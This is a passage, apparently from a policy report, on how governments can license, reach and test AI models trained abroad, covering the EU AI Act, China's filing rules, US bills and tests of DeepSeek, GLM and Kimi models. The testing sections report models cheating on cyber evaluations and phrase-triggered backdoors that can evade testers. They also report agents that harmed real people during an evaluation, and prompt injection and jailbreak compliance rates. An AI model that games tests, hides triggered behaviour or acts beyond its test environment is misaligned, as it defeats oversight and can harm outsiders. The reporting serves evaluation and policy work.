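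Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may then "request" that a provider correct a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that fails to comply can be fined under *Article 101*, as can one that breaks the Act's rules, withholds or falsifies information, or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any developer with a turnover below €500 million.

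Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In urgent cases, the 2026 regulation lets it order interim measures before opening formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, the Commission needs both an initial finding that the provider broke the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. It could not use this power against V4-Pro merely because nobody had examined the model.

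All these orders go to the provider. For most products, EU law also lets the authorities turn to others, such as the importer. The AI Act gives duties to importers and distributors of AI systems, meaning finished applications, but the law firm Freshfields points out that neither role exists for general-purpose models. If DeepSeek ignored a request to withdraw V4-Pro, no importer would have a duty under the Act to stop supplying it. A European company that built V4-Pro into a chatbot would have duties for the chatbot, but a cloud company that only rented out the model would seem to have very few under this part of the law.

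### China's filing system

China comes much closer to requiring model approval. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since 15 August 2023, cover anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, but not companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, a category that in practice includes most public chatbots.

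The Chinese term for the procedure, *bei'an*, means filing for the record and sounds lighter than a licence. But companies wait for the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, to accept the filing before they launch. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The company checks its training data and its model against official requirements and writes a report.
2. It sends the report to the CAC's provincial office, with its test questions and its list of blocked keywords.
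3. The office tries out the model and passes the file to the national CAC.
4. If the CAC accepts the filing, it publishes the name of the service and gives it a number.

A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 sets the pass marks. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Political content comes first in the document's list of risks. A government worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons could borrow the procedure but would need different tests.

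By the end of 2024, the CAC had accepted filings for 302 services. A company that builds a product on a filed model through an API completes a shorter registration with its local office and must display the model's name and number. Officials can therefore easily check whether an app names a filed model.

The Interim Measures do not ban foreign models. Article 20 lets the CAC arrange technical measures against services from abroad that break the rules. The 2024 document also requires a company building a service on someone else's base model to use a filed one. So a Chinese start-up cannot lawfully build a public chatbot on an unfiled American model, even if it runs the model on its own servers. Foreign companies must also comply with China's limits on foreign investment. In November 2024, a senior CAC official told the *Financial Times* that Apple would face a long and difficult process without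 a local partner.

Foreign manufacturers have mostly responded by using Chinese models in the products they sell in China. Samsung used Baidu's Ernie for some AI features of the Galaxy S24 phones it sold there in 2024. In February 2025, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said that Apple would work with Alibaba on AI for iPhones in China. OpenAI did not list mainland China among the places it served, and in July 2024 it began blocking API traffic from there. It did not cite the filing rules as a reason, and security concerns in the United States may have mattered at least as much.

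China's experience is good evidence that a government can enforce an approval requirement for imported models, at least for services that the public can see. It is weaker evidence about safety testing. China also had a strong domestic industry ready to supply substitutes, which many countries lack.

### The Senate plan to block unsafe models

The US Senate negotiators' proposed power to block a model would come with a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) names the main negotiators as Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would cover only the most advanced models and would stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. The senators also discussed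 letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026).

Stan noted disagreement over who would test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to check whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. If the final bill required developers to pass such tests before releasing a model, it would create a system of model approval.

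The plan's duty of care concerns design, which DeepSeek does in Hangzhou, so the bill would need to state clearly that the duty applies abroad. The plan's power to block could apply to offering a model in the United States, so it would raise fewer doubts about its reach. But the drafters would have to define "release" to cover an American website or cloud service hosting weights that DeepSeek uploaded from China.

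Pressure for a stricter bill grew in September. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined other organisations in a letter asking for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026). They also wanted states to keep the right to go further. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill. An earlier bill from the same senators, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would forbid developers to deploy an advanced system unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme.

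By 29 September the main talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill and that any committee markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the November election and the new Congress in January.

### Choices for the drafter

The EU and China have given different answers to the questions that any such law has to settle.

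| Question | EU AI Act | China's filing rules |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule? | First making the model available in the Union | Launching a service for the public |
| Does hosting by another company count? | Yes, but the developer remains the provider | Yes, and the company offering the service must file or use a filed model |
| What if the developer does nothing? | The model stays available until the Commission acts | Nobody may build a public service on the model |
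| What about models already in use when the rules began? | Two years to comply | About a month between publication and the start of the rules |

The first offer in the country is the natural trigger for requiring approval of an imported model, because an authority can see it happen. The law still has to define an offer. A Chinese-language website that a few people in Denmark can open is weak evidence of an offer there. In similar consumer law cases, European courts look for signs that a seller is aiming at a country, such as use of its language or currency. An AI law could use those signs and also cover any model with at least a set number of users in the country, so that a developer cannot avoid approval by leaving its site in English.

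An approval system would need a separate rule for updates. The EU's lifecycle approach saves paperwork, but under an approval system it would let a developer get a cautious first version approved and then change it. The EU has a numerical test only for changes made by other companies, which normally become the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For V4-Pro, a third would be about 5.7 × 10^24 operations, more than the estimated total for the main training run of Moonshot's Kimi K2.

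That is far too high for an approval regime concerned with safety, since a developer can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that amount. It would be better to require a fresh decision when an update adds a dangerous capability or weakens a safeguard that the approval relied on. The developer would have to report such changes, and the authority could repeat its tests from time to time to catch unreported ones.

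The rule has to treat hosting by a third party as entry to the market. Otherwise, DeepSeek could publish its weights, let American clouds sell access and never apply for approval. But if every host needed a separate approval, Microsoft and NVIDIA would each have to submit DeepSeek's V4-Pro for the same tests.

The authority could avoid this by approving the weights once and checking each host separately. It would identify the approved files by a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. Each host would then show that it was running those files with the required safeguards. Checking hosts matters because the same model may respond differently to a dangerous request with DeepSeek's filters than with Microsoft's.

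A developer that publishes weights for free may have no reason to apply for approval. The law can leave the model unapproved, as China does, or let someone else apply. The EU has a narrow version of the second option. If a developer supplies its model only outside Europe and another company builds it into a product sold in the Union, the European Commission still treats the developer as the provider. The company selling the product takes over the provider's duties only if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the European market.

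Taking over those duties could be very difficult because the company would need training documents that it has never seen and that the developer has no obligation to provide. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model has to document only the modification, but a company that just builds the model into a product gets no similar relief.

An approval law could let any host or business user of a model apply based on its own tests, with stricter conditions of use to make up for what the applicant cannot find out about the model's training. The law should also specify whether one applicant's approval covers everyone. If it does, the first company to apply pays for an approval its competitors can also use, so each has a reason to wait for another to apply. A fee shared among them would reduce that incentive.

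An approval law that applied immediately to models already in use would make thousands of businesses stop using software they depended on. The EU's two-year transition avoids that, and the Commission does not ask providers to retrain old models when that is impossible. But many of these models will be obsolete by the time the transition ends in August 2027. A shorter transition could let existing models stay on sale until the authority decided, as long as someone applied for approval within, say, three months.

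Refusing or withdrawing approval raises the same problem later, because a hospital that runs its records system on V4-Pro needs time to switch. An ordinary refusal should therefore come with a wind-down period, which the authority should be able to shorten or waive when it finds an imminent danger.

### Withholding a model

A foreign developer can also refuse to enter the market. Developers have already done this, or delayed entry, in several countries:

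- Google launched its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection authority had asked for more information.
- Apple brought its Apple Intelligence features to American iPhones in October 2024 and to European ones about five months later. It had said that the EU's competition rules for large platforms were the reason for the delay.
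- Meta announced in July 2024 that it would not release its coming multimodal Llama models in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. The licence for Llama 3.2 then denied rights in those models to people and companies based in the EU, although Europeans could use products that others had built with them.
- Tencent, a Chinese developer, published its HunyuanVideo model in December 2024 under a licence that does not apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea.

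These cases show that developers will leave out even a market as large as the EU, but they are poor evidence of how developers would respond to a model approval requirement. Where the companies gave reasons, they cited privacy law, competition law or regulation in general, and none of them was waiting for a government to approve a model. The delays at Google and Apple were also short. An approval regime could cause longer ones, especially in a small country where sales would not cover the cost of an application.

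The licensing requirement is working as intended if a developer withholds a model that would fail the tests. But if the developer stays away because applying is expensive, the country loses a useful product and gains no safety. An authority can make this less likely by accepting tests that a developer has already run for another government, and by publishing how long its decisions take.

Open weights make withholding a model less effective. Meta and Tencent used licence terms to exclude Europeans, but a licence does not stop anyone from downloading the files or passing them on. The EU guidelines do not settle whether such a clause excludes the EU clearly enough when the weights remain on a public website that Europeans can use. If it does, a European company that builds a product on HunyuanVideo could both breach Tencent's licence and take on the provider's duties.

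## Requiring a representative inside the country

A foreign developer may enter the market without having anyone in the country for the authority to deal with. Many laws therefore require foreign companies to appoint a local representative, a person or company in the country that acts on their behalf. At a minimum, the representative receives legal papers for the developer. Some laws also require it to keep documents, answer the authority's questions or, less often, pay when the developer breaks the rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that representatives have different tasks under different EU digital laws, so a drafter has to specify what the representative must do.

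Even a representative who only accepts legal papers can save a lot of time. An American who sues a company in Hangzhou normally has to send the papers through China's Ministry of Justice under the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on delivering court documents abroad, which can take many months. In *Volkswagenwerk AG v. Schlunk* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the treaty does not apply when the plaintiff can validly deliver the papers to an agent inside the United States. A mandatory agent would therefore remove the delay in serving emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act.

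American car safety law requires a foreign manufacturer to name an agent before it offers vehicles for import. If the manufacturer has no agent, the government can serve it by posting the notice in the office of the Secretary of Transportation. If an AI law had a similar rule, a developer could not delay service by failing to appoint a representative.

### Article 54 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 54, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full, a provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative by written mandate before it places a general-purpose model on the Union market. The representative must be established in the EU, and the mandate must empower it to:

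- verify that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties
- keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market
- give the AI Office the information it needs to check compliance, on a reasoned request
- cooperate with the authorities, including when another company has built the model into its own product

The authorities can address the representative as well as the provider, or instead of it.

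The representative's duty to keep documents may be the most useful part of the requirement when the developer is Chinese. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If a representative in Vienna already holds a copy of the documentation, the AI Office can demand it from the representative, which is within its reach. But the copy contains only what the developer chose to write down, and the representative often cannot tell whether it is accurate.

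A representative must end the mandate if it considers, or has reason to consider, that the provider is breaking the Act, and it must immediately tell the AI Office why. The AI Office then gets a warning from someone who has seen the documents, but it loses the local contact just as a dispute is starting. The representative also has a financial reason not to look too closely, because the provider pays it. A drafter could keep the warning but require the outgoing representative to continue accepting legal papers until a successor takes over.

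DeepSeek may not need to appoint a representative for V4-Pro, because the Act exempts open models without systemic risk. Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen3-Max, so it would need a representative to offer that model in Europe, regardless of how much computation it used for training.

Friedl (2025) explains that the importer of a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, must make sure that the foreign provider has appointed a representative. General-purpose models have no importer, so the AI Office has to check.

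Article 54 does not make the representative liable for the provider's breaches. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, authorities can hold a foreign online platform's legal representative liable for the platform's failures. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, let injured people claim against the authorised representative of a manufacturer outside the EU. An AI developer's representative might face such claims, but the money would go to the victims and would not help the AI Office collect a fine.

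### Title IV of the AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September, is mainly a product liability bill. Its Title IV would require a foreign developer to designate an agent for service of process (someone who accepts legal papers) before making an AI system available in the United States. The developer would send the Attorney General the designation, the agent's written acceptance, and both parties' names and addresses, and would report any change within 15 days. The Attorney General would keep a public registry of agents.

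A developer without an agent "may not deploy" any AI system in the United States, and the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction. The agent would hold no documents, answer no questions and carry no liability for the developer.

The title is short, and several gaps would cause trouble in practice:

- The bill never defines "foreign developer", so it is unclear whether the term covers the American subsidiary of a Chinese company.
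- It has no size threshold, and its definition of an AI system takes in most software that makes predictions. A Canadian student with a free photo-sorting app would need an agent.
- The agent must be "a permanent resident of the United States". In immigration law, that phrase describes a non-citizen with a green card. The sponsors presumably meant anyone who lives in the country permanently, but the wording leaves doubt about citizens and about the companies that act as registered agents for a living.
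- The duty begins when a developer makes a system available, whereas the ban is on deploying it. The bill describes a deployer as someone who uses or operates a system. DeepSeek makes V4-Pro available by publishing the weights, but it could argue that it does not deploy the copies that other people run.

Appointing an agent also does not settle whether an American court has jurisdiction over the developer. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law that treated a company's registration in the state as consent to be sued there. The AI LEAD Act has no such clause, so a developer could accept legal papers through its agent and still contest the court's jurisdiction. The government would have a much better argument for jurisdiction if Congress added a sentence to Title IV making the designation of an agent count as consent in cases under the Act.

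The idea reappears in a later and much longer draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn. *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry Act* (2026) has a subtitle on registering foreign developers, which uses the same three headings.

### South Korea's domestic agent

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Under Article 36, an AI company that has no address or place of business in the country and passes certain thresholds must appoint a domestic agent in writing and report the appointment to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The thresholds in the implementing decree include total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year, 10 billion won (about $7 million) in revenue from AI services, and an average of a million daily users in South Korea over three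 months.

The agent submits the results of the safety measures that the Act requires for the largest models. It can ask the ministry whether a system counts as "high-impact", a category similar to the EU's high-risk systems. It also helps the developer meet the duties for those systems. If the agent breaks the law while doing these tasks, the Act treats the violation as the developer's. The developer therefore cannot escape liability by blaming its agent, but the authority still has to collect any fine from a company abroad.

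The thresholds spare small foreign companies the cost of an agent. They could also miss a developer whose models reach South Koreans mostly through other companies' clouds, because the cloud companies' customers may not count as the developer's users and may pay it nothing.

| | EU AI Act, Article 54 | AI LEAD Act, Title IV (proposed) | South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must appoint | Model providers outside the EU, except for open models without systemic risk | Every "foreign developer" of an AI system | AI companies with no Korean address that pass a threshold |
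| Main job | Checking compliance, keeping documents, answering the authorities | Accepting legal papers | Filing safety results and supporting compliance |
| Who answers for the developer's breaches | The provider | The developer | The developer, which also answers for the agent's |
| Public register required | No | Yes | No; the company reports to the ministry |
| Penalty for not appointing | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Injunction against deployment | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |

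The South Korean fine is too small to worry a developer with 1 trillion won in revenue, and the government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

### Who has appointed one

Article 54 does not require anyone to publish an appointment, and the AI Office sees the mandate only if it asks for a copy. Outsiders therefore depend on what developers choose to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic both have Irish subsidiaries that could act as their authorised representatives, but only with a written mandate from the provider.

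DeepSeek has a European representative under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. That appointment concerns personal data and does not satisfy Article 54 of the AI Act. It is not publicly known whether DeepSeek has also appointed a representative under that Act.

Even under privacy law, DeepSeek appointed an EU representative only after months of pressure from regulators. In February 2025, eight German state authorities began a joint review because DeepSeek had no such representative, according to heise online's *Data protection authorities initiate proceedings against DeepSeek*. In May, Greece's data protection authority ordered it to appoint one. According to Digital Policy Alert, DeepSeek named Prighter, a Viennese company that sells this service, on 28 May, and the Greek authority closed its case the next day.

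A month after the appointment, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (2025) declared that DeepSeek was still unlawfully sending German users' data to China.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI is an American company that copies photographs of faces from the internet and sells a search service to police forces. The GDPR applies to it because it processes Europeans' data. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. Enforcement Tracker's *Clearview AI* records that France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied with the first French decision. The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in September 2024, which brought the total to about €96 million.

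Clearview seems to have paid none of its fines. The privacy group noyb put the unpaid total at more than $100 million, according to Briefly's *Clearview AI faces criminal heat for ignoring EU data fines*. Clearview did not object to the Dutch decision, so the Dutch authority considers that the company can no longer appeal, Pinsent Masons reports. The fine is final under Dutch law, but Clearview appears to have no offices, assets or legal representatives in the EU, as Solomon (2025) found, so the authority has nothing to seize.

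The authorities then tried other methods. The Dutch authority banned the use of Clearview in the Netherlands and warned companies that work with it of "hefty fines", according to Fortune (2024). It also threatened further penalties of more than €5 million if the violations continued, and wanted to hold the chief executive personally liable, Biometric Update reported. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria. Unlike an unpaid fine, a criminal case could make it risky for Clearview's managers to travel to Europe.

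In April 2025, three years after Italy fined Clearview, a member of the Italian authority said he was working with the US Federal Trade Commission to notify the company officially, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*. A representative in Milan could have received the notice in a day. But a company that ignores fines can also ignore a requirement to appoint a representative. The GDPR already required Clearview to have one, and the Italian authority had ordered it to appoint one.

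In Britain, Clearview did go to court, arguing that its work for foreign police forces fell outside British data protection law. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal upheld the regulator's jurisdiction (Taylor Wessing, 2025), but the ruling did not resolve how to collect the £7.5 million fine from a company with no British assets.

### 4chan

The British case against 4chan, an American message board, has gone much the same way. In April 2025 the communications regulator, Ofcom, asked for the risk assessment that the UK's Online Safety Act requires, and 4chan did not reply. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) lists the penalties that followed:

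- In October 2025, Ofcom imposed £20,000 for ignoring its requests, plus £100 a day, which eventually reached the maximum of £6,000.
- In March 2026, it imposed another £520,000, of which £450,000 was for failing to keep children away from pornography with age checks.
- It also set new daily penalties totalling £800, to run until 1 June 2026 at the latest. These could add £48,000.

In September 2026, Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the lawsuit 4chan had filed against Ofcom in Washington because Ofcom, as part of the British state, is immune from such suits (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). He did not decide whether Ofcom could collect its fines in the United States, but observed that American courts do not have to enforce foreign penal judgments.

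*Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026), written by 4chan's lawyer, treats these remarks as practically settling the matter. The remarks do not bind other courts, and Byrne is hardly neutral. Still, American courts have long refused to collect other countries' penalties, whether or not free speech is involved. The AI Office would face the same obstacle if it fined an American developer that had no assets in Europe.

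Ofcom has also collected little of the money it has fined companies overall. In a letter to a House of Lords committee, its online safety director reported 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Only two providers had paid, and the £135,000 they paid was less than 2 percent of the total. If a company has British assets, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. Otherwise it has to trace people and property abroad, then hope that a foreign court will recognise the British judgment.

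Two weeks later, Ofcom's chief executive told a committee of MPs that, of the sites that had not paid, four had blocked British visitors and three were running unchanged, according to a report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). The four that blocked visitors suggest that enforcement can change what a company does even when the company doesn't pay. An AI developer that blocked a country's users in the same way would at least stop supplying its model to them directly.

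Ofcom kept demanding the £520,000. *And finally… spin your wheels*, in Scottish Legal News, reported that 4chan's lawyer replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster. 4chan was clearly receiving the letters, so an agent in London would have made little difference. Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies, advertisers or internet providers to stop serving a site, but only while the site is breaching its duties. An unpaid fine is not sufficient grounds for an order, and Griffiths suggested that Parliament change this.

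### When a representative adds enforcement power

A representative is most useful when the developer has no office in the country but earns money there or wants to. The authority can then start a case quickly, and the developer has a reason to answer. If the developer already has a large local subsidiary, the authority can usually find an address and assets without a representative. A developer that only publishes free model weights is more like Clearview, which told the Dutch authority that it had no customers in the EU. Such a developer has little to lose by ignoring the requirement.

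South Korea's privacy regulator had to email its first questions to DeepSeek because the company had no local representative (Christakis and Raj, 2026, *DeepSeek One Year Later*). DeepSeek soon appointed one and, at the regulator's request, suspended new downloads on 15 February 2025. It accepted the regulator's recommendations in April, and downloads resumed on 28 April. In Italy, DeepSeek at first claimed that EU law did not apply to it, and the Italian ban was still in force a year later.

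Christakis and Raj call the GDPR's representative requirement an important enforcement lever, but their account gives more weight to the threat of enforcement behind it. They attribute the better result in South Korea partly to the regulator's reputation for toughness. DeepSeek also wanted its app back in the stores. The representative made the negotiations easier, but probably did not cause DeepSeek to cooperate.

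A government can enforce the requirement by blocking a service, as Brazil did in 2024 with X, the American social network. X closed its Brazilian office in August and said that a Supreme Court judge, Alexandre de Moraes, had threatened to arrest its legal representative. Moraes then ordered internet providers to block X until it obeyed his earlier orders, paid its fines and appointed a new representative. X complied, paying 28.6 million reais (about $5 million), and returned on 8 October.

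The same case shows the danger of making an individual answer for a company. An employee who faces arrest for decisions made in another country is close to being a hostage, and few people would take the job. Financial liability is fairer, but it helps only if the representative has money. A developer could appoint a shell company with no assets, and established firms such as Prighter would probably charge much more or refuse risky clients.

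Customs law has a better model. A foreign corporation that imports goods into the United States must have a resident agent who can accept legal papers and must post a bond backed by an American surety company. If the importer does not pay what it owes, the government can collect from the surety. A $3.65 million bond from a foreign AI developer would cover a year of the FRONTIER Act's penalties for operating without a registration. The surety would check the developer's finances before taking the risk, and that check could give the authority an early sign of trouble.

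The drafter also needs to decide who may serve as the representative. South Korea changed its privacy law in 2025 so that a foreign company with a Korean subsidiary must appoint that subsidiary, because outside agents had often been representatives in name only. An AI law could copy this rule, since a subsidiary is more likely to know the business and have assets. If a developer has no subsidiary, the law could require its representative to have a named employee who can reach the developer's safety staff at any hour, because a compliance firm that only forwards letters would be of little help during a cyberattack.

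A public register would make the requirement easier to enforce through companies that the government can penalize, such as app stores and cloud providers. They could look up a developer before carrying its model, and the law could forbid them to carry models from unlisted developers. The AI LEAD Act would create the register but would not require app stores or cloud providers to check it.

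## Checking a model that was trained abroad

A local representative can hand over a foreign developer's documents, but the authority still has to verify them. Officials can check some claims by running the model. To check the rest, they need access to the developer's records, premises or staff, which in DeepSeek's case are in China.

### What testing can establish

Officials can test a model with published weights without the developer's help. They can measure its capabilities, see which requests it refuses, and check whether its answers favour a particular government. But no test of the finished model will show whether thieves could have copied the weights, whether an early version broke out of its test environment, or how the developer's staff used the model before release.

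Training data and computation leave some traces in a finished model. A model may repeat a passage word for word, which is good evidence that the developer trained on it, but such passages are a tiny part of the training data. Anyone with the weights can count the model's parameters, but the usual estimate of training computation also requires the number of training tokens, which the weights don't reveal.

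DeepSeek's V3 shows how far an outsider can check a developer's training claims. DeepSeek reported that the main run used 14.8 trillion tokens and about 2.66 million chip-hours. With 37 billion parameters active for each token, the usual rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Spread over 2.66 million chip-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip. The Nvidia H800 chips that DeepSeek used can do nearly 1,000 trillion a second at 16-bit precision and about twice that at 8-bit, so the reported figures are realistic. However, if DeepSeek had used twice the tokens and twice the chip-hours, the check would have given the same result.

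DeepSeek's account of its training data is even harder to check. The company said that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but that it had not intentionally included synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of pre-training. Nobody can determine by running the model whether the inclusion was intentional. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades developers on disclosure, notes in its *DeepSeek Transparency Report* that the company did not make clear which material it had crawled itself and which came from existing public datasets.

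| Fact | What the finished model shows | What else the authority needs |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The least it can do | Little, if the weights are public |
| Refusals | How the tested version responds | Separate tests of each host's filters |
| Political bias | How answers differ by topic and language | Little |
| Training data | Fragments | Datasets and purchase records |
| Computation | A rough range, if someone assumes a token count | Training logs, chip inventories, electricity bills |
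| Security of the weights | Nothing | Inspection of premises and computer systems |
| Incidents during training | Nothing | Developer's reports, staff, victims |
| Internal use before release | Nothing | Access logs, staff |

Even capability tests have limits. They show the least a model can do, because better software or more computing time may bring out more. A model can also score well by cheating, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Someone could also train a model to misbehave only when a certain phrase appears, and testers who didn't know the phrase would probably never trigger the misbehaviour. AISI's work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that planting such behaviour through training data may be easier than researchers had believed.

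The testing itself can be dangerous. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. An authority that plans to test imported models for hacking ability needs a secure place to run the tests.

### American tests of DeepSeek

The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The main findings were:

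- The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 percent more.
- Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.
- R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards. The American models complied with 8 percent.
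- The DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on its own machines instead of using the company's service. This keeps the developer from interfering with the test, but the results don't reflect any filters that DeepSeek or a cloud company might add, which is another reason to check each host separately. If the American models ran behind their own companies' filters, some of the gap between 94 and 8 percent comes from the service and not from the model.

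DeepSeek could also object to the examiner. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates." But CAISI itself called the results preliminary and said its measurements had known methodological limitations, according to MeriTalk. An authority that refuses a licence based on tests like these should publish the methods and let the developer challenge the results.

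None of the 19 benchmarks could establish what DeepSeek had trained on, how much computation it had used or how well it protected its weights. The findings on refusals and political bias would be useful for model approval but much less useful for a firm licence, which is mostly about the company's conduct.

### Catching an inflated score

In 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on nine benchmarks and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier. Two of the benchmarks used questions that developers had not seen. This matters because a developer can raise its score on a public test by training on the answers, by accident or on purpose.

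It is hard to prove from benchmark scores that DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on a public test. On a public software benchmark, V4-Pro solved 74 percent of tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81 percent. On PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI built, V4-Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. But GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored almost the same as V4-Pro on both, with 73 and 41 percent, so V4-Pro's low PortBench score may only mean that PortBench is better at separating strong models from weaker ones.

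Private tests are still the best way to check a developer's claims. When the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it rated the model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored well below even the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. CAISI had downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, run them on its own cloud servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that its own setup was right. So officials don't need a foreign developer's help to show that it has exaggerated.

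The same assessment shows why refusals are a weak basis for approving open weights. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused to help build working attacks when the task was not presented as malicious. CAISI tested only the published version and noted that anyone who runs the weights can remove the refusals altogether. In bias tests, the language of the question can affect the answer, so CAISI measured censorship by language when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025.

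### British and American tests of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, AISI and CAISI issued a joint assessment that covered only cyber capabilities (CAISI 2026).

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, and GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open models, scored 24 percent. K3 never took full control of the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

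In the other test, the model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts each, K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. The leading American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the attack once, while the two best models had completed it six and seven times. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The simulation had no defenders, so the result does not show that K3 could break into a well-protected bank. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

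For this comparison, the testers switched off the American companies' outer safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so the public versions would help an attacker less. The estimate of K3's overall cyber ability is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, from earlier in July, gave that model 21.4 percent on ExploitBench instead of 24. The difference is small, but a law that set a pass mark would have to specify whose test setup counts.

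The agencies ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. The weights were not yet public, so the agencies presumably used a hosted service. This creates another problem when the tests are private, because whoever runs the service can read the questions. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI promised to test K3 in the same way as other open models once the weights were public. According to TechInformed, Moonshot has since published the weights and a technical report. AISI's list of posts still had no new K3 results by 25 November.

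The earlier AISI work suggests how much time such tests can give an authority to prepare. On 70 short cyber tasks, V4-Pro performed about as well as a closed American model released five months earlier, and GLM-5.2 about as well as models released four months earlier. An authority that knows what closed models can do today has a few months to prepare before a foreign developer publishes a similar model, even without knowing how the developer will train it.

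The K3 tests could not show how Moonshot had made the model. That was the main question people were asking within a day of the White House accusing the company of copying an American model.

### The accusation against Moonshot

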